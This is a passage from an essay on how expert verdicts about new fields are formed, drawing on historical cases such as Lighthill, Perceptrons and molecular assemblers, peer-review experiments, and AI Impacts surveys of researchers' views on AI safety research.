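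Lighthill also checked the field's track record, as Goldman would advise a novice to do. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He compared such forecasts with those of the previous 25 years, which had failed.

The council published Lighthill's survey with comments by four other scientists, not all of whom worked in AI. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, argued that B should stand for basic research, which aimed to discover what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not brains use them or a factory could afford them. He thought that most of the new concepts in A and C had come from B. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were studying how to use heuristics against it. Because nobody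 yet knew how much heuristics could achieve, he called Lighthill's pessimism "almost an act of faith". But he admitted that Britain had little first-class basic AI research, and that much of its work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories.

Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with Lighthill. He argued that AI researchers took credit for several ideas they had not invented, and thought that refusing the whole field support would be as disastrous as giving it privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who led a theoretical psychology group at Edinburgh, thought AI was valuable mainly as a way to state and test theories of thought. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, objected to Lighthill's categories. Lighthill had put computer chess in category B and robot parcel-packing in category A, so B seemed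 to contain any experimental program without an obvious application.

McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, written at Stanford, complained that Lighthill listed many researchers he had consulted but no specific papers, which made his judgements hard to check. *Comments on JMC's Comments on Lighthill* (1974), by a reader of McCarthy's draft, called the tone much too defensive and advised McCarthy to concede Lighthill's valid points, then define the field in his own way.

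I think that advice identifies the central disagreement, which was about whether AI had aims of its own.

Lighthill's account of the failures was mostly accurate, but someone who accepted Sutherland's definition of B could read the same record as 25 years of useful basic research. Outsiders can judge AI safety in a similar way, by asking what it contributes to better products or to academic theory while ignoring its own aim of preventing disasters.

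The overview in the online edition of Lighthill's report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme began with a meeting in 1982. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, called the result a "shotgun divorce" between researchers who studied the mind and those who built useful systems. Hinton, then a doctoral student of Longuet-Higgins at Edinburgh, later went to the United States after failing to find funding in Britain. A field produces less when it loses money and students, so the limited British results of the following years cannot confirm that Lighthill was right.

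Lighthill's scepticism about the 1980s and about 2000 was correct, but his doubts about general-purpose systems look much worse now. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion with the kind of fast search and human-made scoring he had described, but twenty years later AlphaZero learned to score positions by playing against itself. Language models now handle many subjects without programmers writing down the knowledge for each. Lighthill had refused to base any decision on speculation about the years after 2000. That rule is sensible for a council with a small budget, but anyone who follows it cannot assess a claim about what machines will do in fifty years.

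### Minsky and Papert on neural networks

AlphaZero and the language models are neural networks, which many AI researchers had given up on by the time Lighthill wrote. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed the perceptron, a simple network that learns to classify pictures by adjusting numerical weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT judged it by what they could prove mathematically about what such a device could compute. They were assessing a rival approach, since both were leading figures in symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit symbols and rules.

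The best-known limitation appears with only two inputs. Suppose a unit fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*, where each *x* is 1 for on and 0 for off, and that we want it to fire only when exactly one input is on. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*, and their sum is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. But it must not fire when both inputs are on, so the sum must be at most *t*. No weights and threshold can satisfy all four conditions. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. For example, if a perceptron is to tell whether the number of dark points in a picture is odd, at least one of its detectors must be connected to every point.

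These proofs apply to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with an extra layer can solve the two-input problem easily, but researchers had no good way to train one. Minsky and Papert expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", but they did not prove it.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how people came to believe that the 1969 book *Perceptrons* had shown neural networks to be a dead end. Olazaran attributes this belief to the rise of symbolic AI as an established approach with its own authorities and way of distributing resources. Researchers closer to the work interpreted the same results in different ways. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) follows the main groups separately, including Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which moved towards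 signal processing, and researchers at the Stanford Research Institute, who moved towards symbolic AI and robots. Both had begun to move before 1969, so the book cannot have been the only cause.

The story that a hostile book killed a good idea also warrants some caution. Olazaran notes that people rewrote the official history after neural networks returned in the late 1980s. Papert, in *One AI or Many?*, admits that he is not a neutral observer and compares the standard account to a fairy tale about two sister sciences.

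Neural networks regained favour when researchers popularised backpropagation, a method that trains several layers by passing the error backwards through them. They lost favour again around 2000. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a small programme under Hinton that brought together scattered researchers, including Bengio and Yann LeCun. After a network from Hinton's group won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, companies and students quickly entered the field. The Canadian programme cost little, so its funders could support it without being confident that neural networks would succeed. However, people tell this story because the networks did succeed, and small programmes that supported a bad idea for ten years get much less attention.

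### Smalley on molecular assemblers

A field can also win acceptance even when its best-known early advocate does not. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place, and warned that self-copying machines might get out of control. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry, considered assemblers impossible, and the two argued about them in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003.

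Smalley judged assemblers by whether the chemistry could work. He argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, that there is no room for so many, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed to ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals, so Drexler had to say what other chemistry he would use. Drexler said his machines would control reactions by mechanical positioning, without water. Drexler was defending the claim that assemblers were possible in principle, while Smalley wanted reactions that a chemist could recognise.

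In the same month, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology. Most of the research concerned materials, electronics and medicine, and almost none concerned assemblers, so the growth in funding was not evidence that assemblers were feasible. Supporters of the programme had a reason to define their science in a way that excluded Drexler and his warnings. In 2006 a National Academies panel concluded that nobody could reliably predict what Drexler's kind of manufacturing would eventually achieve, and recommended experiments. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so Smalley's verdict has stood so far, although he did not prove that one is impossible.

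### What the cases can and cannot show

| Field | Judge and criterion | Money and recruits | The verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information theory, 1956 | Shannon, the founder: proof for the core, experiments for new uses | No clear effect | Sound about the rush; the theory lasted |
| Machine translation, 1966 | ALPAC, a mixed committee: cost, quality and need | US funding collapsed, after some projects had already ended | Right about the machines, too narrow about demand |
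| AI, 1973 | Lighthill, an outsider: use to engineering or biology | Almost a decade of low confidence in Britain | Right about the near term, wrong about general methods |
| Neural networks, 1969 | Minsky and Papert, rivals: mathematical proof | Researchers left, some before the book | The proofs stand; the wider pessimism was wrong |
| Molecular assemblers, 2003 | Smalley, a chemist in a neighbouring area: workable chemistry | Nanotechnology grew without assemblers | Unrefuted but unproven |

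The cases are most useful for showing how a verdict can go further than its evidence. ALPAC studied translation from Russian for American officials, and much of the public concluded that machine translation was hopeless. Minsky and Papert proved theorems about single-layer networks, and many people stopped working on multilayer ones. Readers who had not followed the details remembered the conclusion but not its limits. An established scientist who hears that an eminent colleague has dismissed or endorsed AI safety should therefore find out which claim the colleague examined.

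The cases cannot show how often experts are wrong about new fields, because people remember verdicts partly because of how they turned out. Suppose experts reject 100 new fields and are mistaken about 5. Later writers remember 4 of the mistakes, because those fields became famous, but only 2 of the 95 correct rejections. Mistakes then make up 4 of the 6 remembered verdicts, or 67%, when the true rate is 5%. The bias can also run the other way, since a promising field that loses all its funding may never produce the results that would show the experts were wrong. An advocate of AI safety can cite neural networks and a critic can cite phrenology or the ape-language research of the 1970s, but none of these examples shows how likely experts are to be wrong about a new field.

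Whether a verdict looks correct also depends on when it is assessed. The common reading of *Perceptrons* seemed right in 1975, doubtful in 1988, fairly reasonable again in 2002 and plainly wrong after 2012. To estimate how often expert verdicts are wrong, a historian would have to examine every new field that one funder reviewed over some period, including those it approved and those since forgotten, and decide in advance when to check the results.

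## Experiments on how reviewers treat novelty and famous names

Historians can only study verdicts that somebody remembered, but experimenters can choose the papers or proposals themselves, assign them to reviewers at random and change one thing at a time, such as the name on the title page. They seldom know how good the work is, but they don't need to, because if reviewers score the same paper differently when only its author's name changes, the paper's quality cannot be the reason.

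### How often two committees disagree

Reviewers often disagree about a paper even when experimenters haven't altered it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, measured this disagreement at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, when they were its program chairs in 2021. They picked 10% of the submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Neither committee knew the other existed, and the reviewers could not see the authors' names. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reports came out, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203, or 23.0%.

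The committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees that drew lots at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but they were closer to the lottery than to full agreement. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

The disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if one ignores borderline cases, where a committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way. It rises to 26.6% if one excludes the 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which the 23.0% figure counts as agreements. The committees agreed least about which papers deserved special prominence at the conference. One set chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. Those choices depend partly on whether a paper will interest a broad audience, which is closer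 to a judgement of importance than to a check for errors.

The chairs of the 2014 conference had found 25.9% disagreement in a similar test on 166 papers, so the conference had grown more than fivefold without its decisions becoming noticeably more arbitrary. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates 20–25% disagreement at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Huang calls these estimates exploratory. They come from a statistical model of public review scores, and the model's estimate was somewhat too low when Huang checked it against the NeurIPS experiment.

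Researchers in a young field can easily misread results this noisy. Suppose a new group submits four papers of average quality, each with an independent 22.7% chance of acceptance. The probability that all four are rejected is 0.773⁴, or 36%. The group might blame prejudice and a sceptic might conclude that the work is bad, but neither would have much evidence. Chance alone would produce forty rejections in a row only about once in 30,000 tries, but even such a streak would not show whether the papers were weak or the reviewers unfair.

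### Close experts and very new ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied how reviewers judge research that is still only an idea. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease and received 150. The experimenters recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some of whom had published on the disease and some not, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals. Reviewers and applicants did not know one another's identities. The reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its impact on disease care, patients or research.

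The experimenters measured how far a reviewer was from a proposal by comparing the proposal's medical keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The difference between the closest and the most distant pairings was 1.1 points, or about 0.9 after adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers. The standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. Ranking the proposals using only the closest experts' scores would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

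Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers' scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to their own work. If reviewers were marking down applicants they saw as rivals, scores should have dropped suddenly for the closest proposals, but they didn't. Senior and junior reviewers also behaved alike. Boudreau and colleagues think it more likely that experts notice more flaws. This complicates Gieryn's account of boundary-work, because if machine learning researchers judge AI safety more harshly than biologists do, they may be defending their territory or simply seeing more mistakes.

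Closeness to the reviewers can also help an applicant when the reviewers know who the applicant is. Boudreau and colleagues discuss Li's study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health, where members knew the applicants' identities. Proposals that cited committee members were more likely to win funding.

The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance because nobody can randomly vary a proposal's novelty without changing the rest of it. The experimenters calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. They ranked the proposals by this share and used each one's percentile as its novelty score, from 1 for the least novel to 100 for the most. They then compared 689 pairings of reviewers and proposals, controlling for the applicant's publications and citations, the topic,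 and features such as length.

In these data, scores rose with novelty at the lower end, and the penalty for novelty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight line through the data, which puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel, is therefore misleading. The reviewers may have been right to mark down the most novel proposals, because Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel work has worse prospects on average.

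Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies typically take a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. At the medical school, however, reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, so a funder looking for proposals that divided reviewers would not necessarily have found the novel ones.

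Reviewers of finished papers seem less hostile to novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?*, an observational study of 49 journals, reports that reviewers' recommendations had little to do with how novel a paper was. Physics journals showed some connection, with reviewers favouring papers that were both novel and conventional, presumably because these added something unusual to familiar material. Novel papers also received more citations in their first year, which is some evidence that they were not worse, although citations measure attention as well as quality.

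Both findings could be right, because a journal reviewer can see whether an unusual idea worked, while a grant reviewer has to guess. A new field with few results is like a grant applicant, so the medical school's reviewers are probably the better guide. Because the penalty fell mainly on the most novel proposals, a field might avoid much of it by connecting its problem to methods reviewers already know, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did.

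### What reviewers do with other people's scores

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, studied how reviewers react to one another in two medical grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw a range of invented scores presented as coming from other reviewers. The evaluators could then change their own score.

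Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45, both relative to evaluators who saw scores in the same range as their own. In the second competition, evaluators also explained their decisions. About 85% of the comments from people who had seen lower scores dealt with the merits of the proposal, often its weaknesses, compared with 74% from people who had seen higher scores. More of the people who had seen higher scores wrote that they were confident in their original judgement or wanted to be consistent with the others.

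These averages compare somewhat different people. In the first competition, evaluators who had given very high scores could only see lower ones, and those who had given very low scores could only see higher ones. Evaluators who had started in the middle could see either. They lowered their scores by an average of 0.63 points after seeing lower scores and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a gap about as large as the standard errors of the two estimates. Adjusted for the exact starting score, the changes were 0.66 and 0.50. Criticism probably carries more weight than praise, but by less than the main result suggests.

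Even small changes in scores can decide who gets funding. In 160 cases, the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. Evaluators lowered their score in 40 of these cases, raised it in 14 and left it unchanged in 106. When Lane and colleagues recalculated the rankings from these cases, four of ten winners changed in the first competition and two of five in the second. They suggest that sharing scores will lead reviewers to favour safer projects, but they did not measure how risky the projects were.

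A student who hears that a respected professor thinks little of AI safety is in a similar position to these evaluators, and might be influenced more by that criticism than by another professor's praise. But the evaluators saw anonymous numbers without reasons, whereas readers of the Montreal mailing list knew who was objecting and could read Krueger's replies.

### The same paper under different names

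*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a single finance paper to test how an author's name affects reviewers. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, had written the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, showing each of them Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Smith and Inoua also co-wrote *Nobel and novice*.

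The editor received 534 reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author, since the name could not have influenced their decision to take part. They made these recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
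| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Smith's track record could justify part of this difference, but these reviewers, unlike Goldman's novices, could read the paper and judge it themselves. Those who saw Smith's name gave better ratings even to the figures and tables, which were the same in every copy.

Unknown authors may suffer less in practice than the last row of the table suggests. Another group of reviewers received an invitation that already named Inoua. Those who accepted gave milder reviews than those who accepted an anonymous invitation, perhaps because people who mind an obscure author had declined. With this group, Inoua's disadvantage relative to fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

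Huber and colleagues used one paper and one extremely famous author. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran a broader test at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Four reviewers read each paper, only two of whom could see the authors' names and affiliations. Because all four read the same paper, differences in paper quality cannot explain a difference between the two pairs. Reviewers who saw the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies, according to *The present and future of peer review*, an overview of research on the subject. The overview describes a similar preference for prestigious American and other English-speaking institutions among reviewers of medical conference abstracts.

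Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) summarises a study in which hiding authors' names did not benefit the lowest-ranked third of research groups, and reviewers disagreed with one another more when they could not see who had written a paper. Some of the agreement among reviewers who know the authors may therefore come from shared opinions of the authors. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) reports that a more recent field study by Tim Pleskac and colleagues, which also compared the two kinds of review, found a more complicated effect on fairness than many people expect.

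New fields attract newcomers, who have no reputation for reviewers to notice. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. It reports that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, after adjusting for each conference's size, age and reputation. The study was observational, so conferences that hide names may also be more open to newcomers for other reasons.

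### From one paper to a whole field

These reviewers judged finished manuscripts or short proposals, not whole fields, and in the experiments on novelty and shared scores they all worked in medicine. The medical school had already decided that endocrine disease deserved funding, so a low score there reflected doubts about the proposal, whereas a critic of AI safety may be rejecting the subject itself.

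Huber and colleagues asked reviewers whether the paper's subject was worthy of investigation, which is the closest these experiments come to testing a claim of importance. Reviewers who saw Smith's name agreed more strongly than those who saw no name, while Inoua's name made no significant difference. An eminent name can apparently make a question seem more worth asking, even to people who have the whole paper to read. However, the paper's question was about finance, which is very different from the claim that humanity may lose control of its machines.

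Most of these experiments study people who have already agreed to read a paper, but established scientists can also ignore a new field. The finance experiment is more realistic because it also recorded who accepted the invitation to review. Among researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. A famous supporter may therefore attract some extra readers to a new field, although the name had a much larger effect on what reviewers thought of the paper.

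The result about distance may not hold for people outside a discipline. Boudreau and colleagues note that all their reviewers were medical researchers, so the distances between them were more like those between subfields. If the trend continued indefinitely, a geologist would rate AI safety work more favorably than a machine learning researcher would. That might happen with a technical paper whose flaws a geologist would miss, but it is much less likely with an argument about human extinction, which a geologist can find absurd without spotting any technical flaw. Tests in which AI researchers read safety arguments provide more direct evidence.

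A small bias can matter more to a field than to any one paper. Suppose reviewers accept 20% of a new field's papers but 22.7% of equally good papers from other fields. Nobody could detect the difference in a single decision. Over many papers, luck tends to even out, but the bias continues to lower the field's acceptance rate, and *The present and future of peer review* warns that small biases can accumulate into large disparities. In a new field, authors with fewer papers would find it harder to get academic posts and then to train students who submit papers of their own.

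A bias against novelty should weaken as a field ages, at least if reviewers are reacting to new combinations of topics, which is the kind of novelty Boudreau and colleagues measured. A combination stops being new once enough people have published on it. The first people to work on alignment would therefore have faced the largest penalty. But much of their money came from private donors, so there may be few rejected grant proposals from those years to test this with.

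## Surveys of AI researchers on the importance of safety research

The reviewers in those experiments judged one paper or proposal at a time. Survey researchers have asked AI researchers about safety research as a whole, including whether it deserves more priority than it gets. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the longest series of these surveys, polling authors from leading AI venues four times since 2016.

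In AI Impacts' latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts had emailed 19,874 people who published in 2023 at one of six venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. It received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' announcement of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents a year earlier.

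### Support since 2016

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presents the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) presents the second and third. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to how much it does now, which is very close to asking whether respondents accept the claim that the field is important.

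Most of the rise came between 2016 and 2022, when support grew by 22 percentage points, which is too much to be sampling error. AI Impacts gives most questions to a random subset of respondents. If half of all respondents answered this question in each year, the standard error of that increase would be about 4.5 points. The two-point rise from 2023 to 2024 is about one standard error, so support may not have changed.

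Opinion can change even when the level of support stays the same. AI safety research grew a good deal over these years, so a researcher who wanted more than the current amount in 2024 was asking for a larger total than one who gave the same answer in 2016. The respondents were also largely different people. AI Impacts invites recent authors to each survey instead of following a fixed group, and the big conferences gained many new authors between the first two surveys. Some of the increase in support may therefore come from newcomers who already favoured safety research rather than from sceptics who changed their minds.

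### What respondents thought of Russell's argument

AI Impacts also showed some respondents an excerpt from an essay by Stuart Russell and asked three questions about it. Russell is concerned about a machine that makes very good decisions in pursuit of an objective its designers specified badly, rather than about machines becoming conscious and turning on people. He adds a short version of the instrumental convergence argument.

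He explains the danger of a bad objective with a little mathematics. Suppose the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the system's objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score on the objective and may raise it slightly. For example, if an engineer sets a system to maximise a factory's output and leaves the river out of the objective, the system will allow any amount of pollution for one more unit of output, even if people care about the river.

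The first question was whether the argument points at an important problem. The others were how hard the problem is and how valuable it is to work on today, compared with other problems in AI.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important problems in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | No majority |

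AI Impacts' announcement and Portfolio's article give no 2024 results for these questions, so the comparison stops at 2023.

In 2016, 11% of respondents said the problem was not real and another 19% said it was not important. A larger share, 63%, said that working on it at the time was less valuable or much less valuable than working on other AI problems. By 2022 that share had fallen to 40%.

The gap between the first and third rows is the clearest evidence in these surveys that scientists judge the size of a problem separately from the usefulness of working on it. Aaronson took this position before language models changed his mind, and apparently a good part of the machine learning community did too. The answers about difficulty are harder to interpret, because a hard problem may need more people, but a supervisor may also decide that a doctoral student would spend four years on it with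 nothing to publish.

Respondents could support safety research without accepting the more dramatic arguments for it. In 2016, AI Impacts asked them about the argument that an "intelligence explosion" would occur, in which AI systems do nearly all research and speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Half gave this argument at most a 40% chance of being broadly correct, and 29% gave it more than 60%. Nearly half of those who answered the priority question still wanted more safety research.

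### Two surveys with other questions

Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in the autumn of 2019 and found that 68% wanted to give AI safety more priority. They compare this with 47% in 2016, but the 21-point difference may not mean that support rose by that much.

However, the two groups of researchers defined safety differently. AI Impacts meant research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable. Its examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret, policy research, and the study of long-term existential risk. Zhang and colleagues described safety as work on making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operator intends. Under the second definition, a respondent could support AI safety without thinking about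 catastrophe or even risk, since nearly every engineer wants a more robust product. Some of the 21-point difference may therefore come from the definition alone. AI Impacts got 69% with its own definition in 2022, so opinion probably did shift between 2016 and 2022, but these figures don't show how much of the shift had happened by 2019.

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents to rate their familiarity with AI safety from 0 (never heard of it) to 4 (had worked on it), and the average was moderate. So most of these researchers knew roughly what the subject was when they said it deserved more attention, but few can have known it well.

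*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael and colleagues, reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Its main analysis covers 327 people who had published at least twice in the discipline's leading venues over the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who had. Of the 327, 58% agreed that understanding the possible development of artificial general intelligence and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for their discipline. Only 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

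Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others in the community would answer, and some of the guesses were far off. Respondents expected 47% of the community to believe that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also overestimated how much others valued benchmarks, and underestimated how many thought that linguistic structure, built-in assumptions and ideas from other disciplines mattered.

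Scientists often infer what everybody in a discipline thinks from talks, social media and a few famous laboratories. If language researchers could be 30 points wrong about their own colleagues' views, outsiders should not put much weight on such impressions. The same kind of error could have kept people away from AI safety. A researcher who privately thinks the problem is serious, but wrongly assumes that all her colleagues find it ridiculous, has a reason to stay quiet, and her silence helps mislead the others. However, the largest errors in this survey were about research methods, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

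### Who replies

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 did not take part. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to take part, the results will overstate how worried researchers are as a whole.

The size of the possible error is easy to calculate. Suppose a share *s* of all researchers hold some opinion and are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. The share of respondents who hold it will then be

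*p* = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*), which gives *s* = *p* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*p*).

Paul Christiano raised this kind of case in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, and he asked what would follow if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer. By the formula, the true share would be 18%. That is less than half the published figure, but still a lot of people to hold such an opinion about their own technology. The same threefold bias would reduce the 72% who wanted more safety research in 2024 to 46%, and a twofold bias would reduce it to 56%. Most AI researchers would therefore favour more safety research unless those who favour it were roughly 2.6 or more times as likely to answer.

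In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that the bias is unlikely to be anywhere near that large. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance at the questions on extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questionnaire left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

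AI Impacts also paid respondents, at $50 each in 2023, to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. It then compared respondents with people who had not replied. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only around a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation would have made the results slightly less alarming.

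Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% of those AI Impacts surveyed said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, which is a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety researchers in the sample. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median chance of 5% that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, the same as the median for the whole sample.

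This is a good reply to the charge that activists produced the headline number. It does not rule out other biases, since people who find AI exciting or alarming in general may have been more likely to respond. Grace also applied the test to the extinction estimates but not to the question about research priorities. People with a stake in safety research have a more obvious motive to ask for more of it than to give any particular probability of extinction, so it would be useful to test the 72% in the same way.

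She is less convincing on the response rate. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton (2003), in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%. By that standard, the AI Impacts rate is normal for a survey of its size. But a normal rate doesn't rule out bias, since other large surveys may have the same problem. The rate has also halved since 2016, which leaves more room for self-selection in the latest survey than in the first.

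Grace compares her survey favourably with one by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), who questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers but had a response rate of 4%. She also faults them for apparently excluding 20% of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts later excluded 23% of the replies to its own 2024 survey, but it did so because those people should not have been invited.

Another suspicion is that funding biased the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the 2023 survey to effective altruism, whose critics say its preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention from present harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Grace answers that funding for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then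 introduce bias to thank the donor. Her argument makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but it is a weaker defense of the choice of topics, because people who worry about extinction will write more questions about it, even if they report the answers honestly.

### Wording and assumptions

The critics quoted in Scientific American objected more to the survey's questions than to its sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions reflected the outlook of people who already worry about existential risk. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all AI researchers accept. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, complaining that AI Impacts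 had asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Dietterich is right that the question on the long-run effects of such machines starts from that assumption. His complaint does not apply to the general question about extinction, in which AI Impacts asked only for the probability that future advances in AI would cause it. The questionnaire also covered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality, and AI Impacts points out that half the respondents answered those questions before seeing any mention of extinction.

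Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about eleven specific scenarios over the next thirty years, and for each one, at least a third of participants thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But these questions were separate from the one about extinction, and respondents who gave a 5% chance of extinction did not have to say what they thought would cause it. Two people could give the same number while imagining different events, one of which might have nothing to do with the problem Russell described.

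Small changes in wording affect some answers. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates are so far apart. Even within the question about tasks, respondents given a probability and asked for a year put the 50% date 17 years away, while those given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away.

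AI Impacts addresses this problem by asking several versions of a question and reporting the results of each. In 2023, its three questions about extinction, which differed in details such as whether they set a hundred-year deadline, produced medians of 5% or 10%. These medians varied much less than the dates did, but the three questions are also more alike than the ones about "tasks" and "occupations".

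The question about research priorities has the advantage of requiring no skill with probabilities, but respondents can choose "more" without giving anything up, because AI Impacts did not ask which other research should lose money or people. In the third Russell question, respondents had to compare work on alignment with work on other AI problems, and far fewer favoured alignment.

### Whether AI researchers are the right experts

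Goldman would want to know whether the survey respondents have any expertise on the question. They know how AI systems work, but Grace and colleagues themselves describe them as experts in AI research and not in AI forecasting. Their past forecasts support some caution. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year in the previous six. It moved a further five years closer in the 2024 survey. Revising the estimate by thirteen years in a single year shows that the researchers did not know much about the date to begin with.

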